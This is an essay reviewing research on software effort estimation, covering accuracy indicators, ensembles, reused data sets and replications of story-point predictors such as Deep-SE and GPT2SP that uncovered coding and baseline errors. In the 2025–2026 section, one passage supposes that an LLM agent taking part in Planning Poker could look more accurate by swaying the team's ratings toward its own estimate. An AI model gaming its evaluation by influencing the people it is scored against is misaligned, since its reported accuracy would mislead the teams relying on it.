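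The test also assumes that errors are roughly normal with equal variance, which skewed effort data violate. A researcher can take logarithms of the absolute errors first, but this changes the indicator and can change the ranking. Suppose one method misses by 10 hours on one project and 1,000 on another, while a second method misses by 200 hours on both. The second method has the lower MAR, at 200 hours against 505. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to hours gives typical errors of 100 hours for the first method and 200 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

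### Why so many methods tie

Menzies and Shepperd plotted how often each of 90 methods lost to the others on 20 data sets. On the telecom data, which cover 18 projects, 89 of the methods had no losses. Kemerer's data set, with 15 projects, had the next fewest losses.

Small samples are an obvious reason why comparisons end in ties. With 18 projects, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting one method's advantage over another only if the advantage is at least about 0.7 standard deviations of the differences between their errors. The test usually misses smaller advantages, so the methods are counted as tied.

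The 90 methods are also less varied than they might appear, because many differ in only one step. Menzies and Shepperd describe them as every combination of nine learning techniques with ten ways of preparing the data. All the methods also fail to predict the same unexpected events. If a project overran because a key programmer left, no formula based on the project's size and programming language could have predicted the overrun. Such events add error to every method's score and make the differences between methods harder to detect.

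When methods tie, a company can choose the one that is cheapest to use or easiest to explain. Dejaeger and colleagues recommend regression and trees partly because a manager can check whether the model agrees with experience. But they caution that small differences in accuracy can matter when budgets are large.

### Combining methods instead of choosing one

If no single method is reliably best, a company can average the estimates of several. In *On the value of ensemble effort estimation*, Kocaguneli, Menzies and Keung (2012) ranked 90 single methods using 20 data sets and seven indicators, and identified 13 that performed consistently well. They combined the best 2, 4, 8 and 13 of these into 12 ensembles. Ten of the 12 significantly outperformed all 90 single methods, and the best ensemble's ranking was very stable.

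Averaging helps when methods make different mistakes. If m unbiased methods have errors with the same variance s², and the correlation between any two methods' errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

Combining four methods reduces the standard deviation of the error by 21% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but by only 4% if the correlation is 0.9. Effort estimation methods share many of their largest errors, so an ensemble needs methods that work in different ways.

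An ensemble can also keep a steady rank because it is a compromise. Suppose one member estimates the mean and another the median. Averaging them gives an estimate between the two, which comes second on MMRE, MAR, MMER and squared error, but never far behind the winner. This is useful if nobody knows which summary of effort the company needs, but the estimates would still be too low for a budget.

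The researchers tested the ensembles on the same 20 data sets on which the member methods had already performed well. The best single methods had the same advantage, so the comparison was not obviously unfair, but it does not show how well an ensemble chosen on some data sets would do on others. In *Ensemble effort estimation*, a commentary on the study, Aranda (2012) similarly notes that the winning combination may not be the best one for another company. Kocaguneli and colleagues suggest that practitioners start with two learning techniques and build more combinations only if the results are unsatisfactory.

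Later research has turned to how estimates should be combined. *On the Value of Combiners in Heterogeneous Ensemble Effort Estimation* (Hosni, 2023) studies the rules for merging estimates in ensembles of at least two different techniques. Other researchers have kept looking for a single procedure that adapts to each data set. Xia (2019) tested one, called ROME, on 1,161 traditional and 446 agile projects. In most cases, ROME gave the best estimates of the methods compared, which included the ATLM and LP4EE baselines.

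### How many independent data sets are there?

Nine of the 20 data sets in Menzies and Shepperd's plot are subsets of three others in the plot: three parts of COC81, three centres from NASA93, and three parts of Desharnais. That leaves 11 separate sources. The total of nearly 1,200 projects that Aranda gives for the ensemble study also appears to include the projects in these subsets twice.

A method that does well on NASA93 will tend to do well on its parts, so winning on all four is much weaker evidence than winning on four unrelated data sets. Jalali's tables have the same problem on a smaller scale because they cover 19 overlapping subsets of two data sets. Drawing hundreds of random subsets makes the ranking more precise for those projects, but it cannot show whether the ranking would hold for projects from elsewhere.

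The projects are also old. The Albrecht data set, one of the 20, describes IBM projects completed in the 1970s. Researchers have reused sets like Desharnais so often that people designing a new method usually know what worked on them before. A method can therefore suit these projects unusually well even if each project is left out of the training data when the method is tested on it, as in cross-validation.

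Dejaeger and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence. An earlier survey had found 31 public data sets, but only three had more than 50 projects. The team contacted companies and other researchers and obtained four larger sets. This broadened the evidence but made it harder for others to check. Shape of Code's *Software effort estimation is mostly fake research* (2021) blames the shortage on researchers' reluctance to go into industry and collect the data that realistic models need. That is harsh on the researchers who did collect such data, but running more tests on the same projects cannot replace gathering data on new ones.

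### Optimizing several indicators at once

Counting wins across indicators also combines measures of different things, so the result depends on which indicators are included. With MMRE, MAR and MMER, perfect estimates of the median beat perfect estimates of the mean on two of the three indicators. If squared error replaces MMRE, the mean wins on two of the three.

An alternative is to keep the indicators separate. Minku and Yao, in *An Analysis of Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Training Ensemble Models*, build on earlier work that trained models on three indicators at once: MMRE, Pred(25) and LSD, the logarithmic standard deviation. An evolutionary algorithm trains the models by repeatedly making small changes to a population of them and keeping the better ones. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. The algorithm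 favours models that no other model dominates. These form the Pareto front, along which improving one indicator worsens another.

The four forecasters in the earlier log-normal example, who differ only in how high they estimate, show what such a front looks like.

| Estimate, as a share of mean effort | MMRE | Pred(25) | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.45 | 29% | 0.81 |
| 0.84 | 0.54 | 33% | 0.63 |
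| 1.00 | 0.67 | 31% | 0.60 |
| 1.20 | 0.87 | 27% | 0.63 |

The estimate at 1.20 is eliminated because the mean is better on all three indicators. The other three estimates remain because each is best on one indicator. A company can then see that moving from the median to the mean improves LSD slightly but worsens MMRE considerably, and decide which it needs.

The front still depends on which indicators the researchers include. If they had included MMER, the estimate at 1.20 would have stayed on the front, because it scores best on MMER. Averaging the models on the front into one ensemble also hides the trade-off again. The earlier work had given promising results on the three indicators and on others, but Minku and Yao noted that nobody knew how well ensembles trained on other measures would do.

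Sarro, Petrozziello and Harman (2016), in *Multi-objective software effort estimation*, chose goals that compete less directly. Their algorithm looks for estimates with a low MAR and uses confidence intervals to account for their uncertainty. On five public data sets with 724 projects, it did significantly better than baselines, established methods and three alternative versions of itself. Because MAR is its only accuracy indicator, the algorithm still favours estimates of the median, but a planner who knows how uncertain an estimate is can add a suitable margin.

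## Did the disagreement return in the prediction of story points?

The comparisons described so far mostly concern whole projects. Agile teams plan only a few weeks at a time, so they mainly need estimates for single tasks, usually in story points. Researchers who predict story points have largely avoided MMRE in recent years, and many compare their methods with simple baselines, but they still got contradictory results. Two well-known methods appeared to beat every baseline until other researchers found errors in the calculations.

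### What a story point measures

A story point is a team's rating of how big a task is compared with the team's other tasks. A task rated 2 should take about twice the effort of a task rated 1. Many teams choose ratings through Planning Poker, in which each member picks a card from a set such as 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 40 and 100. The members then discuss their differences and vote again until they agree.

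Teams convert story points into time using their velocity, the number of points they complete per iteration. In *A deep learning model for estimating story points*, Choetkiertikul, Dam and colleagues (2016) give the example of a team that completes 20 points every two weeks and has 100 points of work left, so it should need ten weeks to finish.

The "actual" value in this research is therefore the team's own estimate. A method that perfectly predicts story points reproduces the team's judgement, including its mistakes, and may still predict effort badly. Readers also cannot convert an error of two points into hours without knowing how fast that team works. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Software Effort Estimation* (2022) blurs the distinction between story points and effort by describing story points in terms of man-hours.

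Teams also use different scales. In the data that Choetkiertikul and colleagues collected, the average task has 2.1 points in the DuraCloud project and 15.5 in Moodle. An error of two points is about as large as the average DuraCloud task but small for a Moodle task. Averaging MAR over projects therefore gives more weight to teams that use large numbers.

Relative error also works poorly on these scales. MRE is undefined for a task rated 0. If a method's estimates are also values from the card set, Pred(25) counts only exact matches, because neighbouring cards differ from the actual rating by at least a third.

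### Deep-SE and its replication

Choetkiertikul and colleagues collected 23,313 tasks from 16 open-source projects and trained a neural network to predict each task's story points from its title and description. They called the method LD-RNN in the 2016 preprint, but it became known as Deep-SE after the 2019 journal version. For each project, they trained the network on the oldest 60% of tasks, used the next 20% to choose settings, and tested it on the newest 20%.

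The Deep-SE study used MAR and SA instead of MMRE and Pred because earlier studies had found MMRE and Pred unstable and biased towards underestimation. Its baselines were random guessing and two constants, the mean and median story points of past tasks. Deep-SE had the lowest MAR on all 16 projects, averaging 2.09 points against about 2.8 for the best baseline. Its average SA was 52.7%. Of the 48 comparisons with baselines, 45 were statistically significant.

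In *Agile Effort Estimation*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro repeated the experiment with the same tasks, data splits and main indicator. They also tested Deep-SE on 31,960 tasks from 26 projects, 12 of which were also in the original data.

| Analysis | Projects | Deep-SE better than the median on MAR | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Replication, large ratings capped | 16 | 8 | 4 |
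| Replication, no capping | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Larger data set, no capping | 26 | 10 | 4 |

The indicator cannot explain the change of verdict, because both studies judged the methods by MAR. The first clue to the cause came from the constant baselines, since the median of a fixed set of tasks never changes, while a neural network's results can vary between training runs. Tawosi and colleagues could reproduce the published baseline results only by adding 1 to every mean and median estimate. On the Mesos project, this raised the median baseline's MAR from 1.11 to 1.73.

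This error does not explain the whole change. If we keep Deep-SE's published results and correct only the median baseline, Deep-SE still has the lower MAR on at least 11 of the 16 projects. In the replication's runs, it has the lower MAR on only eight. Tawosi and colleagues attribute the differences in Deep-SE's results to the randomness of training. A single training run per project is therefore weak evidence when the methods are this close.

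They found another problem in the program code, which replaced every rating above a project's 90th percentile with the value at that percentile. The paper did not mention this step. Removing extreme values from the training data can be reasonable, but the code also changed the test data, where a real user could not know the ratings in advance. The original researchers said they had not intended this.

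Capping makes every method look better because large tasks produce the biggest errors. On the Data Management project, Deep-SE's MAR was 3.70 with capping and 5.86 without it, while the median's was 4.28 and 6.19, so removing the cap shrank Deep-SE's advantage from 14% to 5%. The same code may have affected a 2021 study of 4,727 tasks at a healthcare data company, which found that Deep-SE beat the baselines. If that study capped the ratings only for Deep-SE, Deep-SE had an unfair advantage.

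The two studies also used different significance tests. The preprint used the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, while the replication used the unpaired rank-sum test, which may miss some real differences. This could have reduced the number of significant results in the replication, but it cannot affect which method had the lower MAR.

Data splits were also a problem when researchers trained Deep-SE on one project and tested it on another. In 11 of 16 such experiments, more than 97% of the training tasks dated from after the target project had started, so they would not have been available for a real forecast. In five experiments where Tawosi and colleagues trained Deep-SE only on older tasks, the median always had a lower MAR than Deep-SE.

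An older classifier that uses word frequencies, which had been Deep-SE's main rival, did no better. On 14 of the 26 projects in the larger data set, its MAR matched the median's to two decimal places. It had probably learned to give almost every task in those projects the same rating.

Tawosi and colleagues suggest that similar wording may be a poor guide to a task's size. They list five tasks from the Spring XD project that concern related features, mostly a messaging system called Kafka. The team rated them between 1 and 8 points. A request to document a feature can use much the same words as a request to build it.

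### GPT2SP and the return of rank reversal

In 2022, Fu and Tantithamthavorn introduced GPT2SP, which adapts the language model GPT-2 to predict story points. They used the 16-project data set, judged accuracy by MAR, and compared GPT2SP with Deep-SE and the mean and median baselines. They reported that GPT2SP's MAR was 6% to 47% lower than Deep-SE's when both learned from the same project's past tasks, and that GPT2SP significantly outperformed the baselines.

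Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro found a bug in the code that calculated MAR and submitted a correction, which the GPT2SP developers accepted. Their second replication report, also titled *Agile Effort Estimation*, gives the results with the corrected code. GPT2SP had a lower MAR than the median on six projects, significantly so on three, and a lower MAR than Deep-SE on six, significantly so on two. The indicator and the data were the same, so the original conclusion had depended on a coding error.

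The report also gives SA and the median absolute error (MdAE), the middle value of a method's absolute errors. The next table shows each method's average SA over the 16 projects and the number of projects on which it came first.

| Method | Average SA | Lowest MAR | Lowest MdAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of past tasks | 41.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Deep-SE | 40.8% | 3 | 12 |
| GPT2SP | 40.5% | 5 | 4 |
| Mean of past tasks | 27.4% | 0 | 0 |

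On average, two neural networks that read the text of each task did no better on SA than always predicting the median. Without that comparison, an SA of 41% would have looked respectable. On Appcelerator Studio, the median reached an SA of 57%. A constant prediction usually can't score above 50%, so the test tasks there must have differed from the tasks used for guessing.

Using MdAE instead of MAR reverses the ranking. The median baseline comes first on half of the projects by MAR but on none by MdAE, while Deep-SE comes first on three by MAR and twelve by MdAE. The report bases its conclusions on MAR, as the original study did, and includes MdAE only for completeness. A researcher who had chosen MdAE in advance could have reported that Deep-SE clearly beat both the baselines and its successor.

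Some of this reversal may come from rounding. Teams nearly always use whole numbers, and so does the median baseline, while Deep-SE and GPT2SP give fractional estimates. Suppose that 30% of tasks have 1 point, 40% have 2 and 30% have 3:

| Estimate for every task | MAR | MdAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Neither constant uses any information about individual tasks, yet 1.5 halves the MdAE. The constant with the lowest MdAE is the midpoint of the narrowest range that contains half of the tasks, which here is 1 to 2. The median has the lowest MAR of any constant but not the lowest MdAE, so it is too weak a baseline for MdAE.

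Deep-SE may also be genuinely better at estimating ordinary tasks. The size of the worst errors does not affect MdAE, so a method can score well while badly misjudging the largest tasks. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by rounding all estimates to the team's scale and rescoring them.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies use much larger language models. *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (Bui, Dam and Hoda, 2025) describes software agents that join a team's Planning Poker session. An agent can explain its estimate, discuss it with people and other agents, and revise it over several rounds. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters on past tasks and reported that it outperformed earlier deep-learning methods in most cases. Participants in a separate study liked working with the agents.

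Beating Deep-SE or GPT2SP is weak evidence of accuracy by itself, because the median does about as well as either. An agent that joins the discussion can also look more accurate by persuading the team to move a rating toward its own estimate, just as Jørgensen's supplier looked more accurate by cutting corners to stay near a quote. Researchers can avoid this by having the team rate each task before seeing the agent's estimate.

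*Agile Story-Point Estimation* (Maha, Rahman and Roy, 2026) tested a method that resembles estimation by analogy. For each new task, a program finds two to four past tasks with similar text and gives them, with their ratings, to a small language model, which suggests a rating. The study used 23 of the 26 projects in the larger replication data set and reported MAR and MdAE. Wilcoxon tests showed no significant improvement over four earlier methods, including Deep-SE.

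These tests had little power because Maha and colleagues ran them separately on groups of 12, 6 and 5 projects. The comparison may also favour the new method. They describe only training and test sets, so they appear to have used the test tasks to choose the number of similar tasks and the randomness of the model's answers.

They did not include a constant baseline, but the first replication gives the MAR of always predicting the median for the same projects. The better-performing version of the new method beats the median on eight projects, ties on one and loses on 14. This comparison is approximate because the studies did not use identical training sets.

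Moodle is the most striking exception, with a MAR of 2.1 points for the new method and 6.3 for the median. The published errors are consistent with a median of 8 and recent tasks mostly rated 1, so the team may have changed its scale over time. If so, the median of recent tasks would be a fairer baseline than the median of all past tasks.

Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, returned to the original 16 projects and tested four models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. They asked for ratings first with no examples from the project, then with five. They measured accuracy by the ratings' correlation with the team's own, using both Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, and Spearman's rank correlation.

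| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model trained on comparisons between tasks | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Kimi K2, no examples | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no examples | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, five examples | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The earlier model comes from *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025). It was trained on judgements about which of two tasks was bigger, using 80% of each project's data.

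Shetty and colleagues say they had too few results for significance tests, but their 16 projects are enough for a sign test. Without examples, Kimi K2 has a higher Spearman correlation than the earlier model on 14 projects (p = 0.004). DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher Pearson correlation on 11, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Adding five examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's Pearson correlation on all 16. This is good evidence that examples help and that the text contains some information about the ratings. However, the tasks have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the ratings during training.

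Correlation is a reasonable way to evaluate a model that ranks tasks by size. It may also suit planning if a team uses only the model's ratings, because ratings twice as high as the team's own would just double its velocity. But if the team mixes the model's ratings with its own, the two need to be on the same scale, and correlation doesn't measure whether they are.

Correlation also rules out the baseline that caused trouble for Deep-SE and GPT2SP. A constant has no correlation with anything, since its values do not vary, so these results cannot show whether the models would beat the median on MAR. We can estimate how much the best result might be worth on squared error. With ideal rescaling, a Pearson correlation of 0.45 reduces the root-mean-square error by

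1 − √(1 − 0.45²) ≈ 11%

compared with always predicting the mean. That would be a real but modest improvement, and the models' raw ratings may not achieve it.

The paper also seems to contain a copying error. In the table of results with examples, Gemini's Spearman correlations under one way of choosing examples match DeepSeek's under another to four decimal places on all 16 projects, so the average of 0.43 is probably not Gemini's own result. This affects the paper's conclusion that, for all four models, examples covering a project's full range of ratings work better than examples of its most common ratings. For Gemini, only the duplicated figures support that conclusion, since its average Pearson correlation is slightly lower with the full-range examples.

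### Which faults persist

Tawosi and colleagues list the indicators used in seven earlier studies of story-point prediction. The 2011 study used MMRE, MMER and Pred(25), and the 2016 study used MMRE. The five studies from 2018 to 2022 used none of these. Four reported MAR, three of them with SA, and the other used classification measures. Neither Maha and colleagues nor Shetty and colleagues use MMRE or Pred(25). These few studies cannot show how common the old indicators still are in effort estimation generally.

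Constant baselines have not become equally standard. The original Deep-SE and GPT2SP studies both included them, although errors spoiled the comparisons. The two studies from 2026 do not include them. Significance testing is also inconsistent, since only one of the 2026 studies uses it.

Open data and code have made mistakes easier to correct. Tawosi and colleagues were able to find the altered baselines, the capping and the GPT2SP bug because the original researchers had published their code.

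But corrections do not always reach later papers. The second replication report appeared in 2022. Maha and colleagues left GPT2SP out of their comparison because of the bug. However, *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* still calls it state of the art, and Shetty and colleagues repeat the claim without mentioning the replication.
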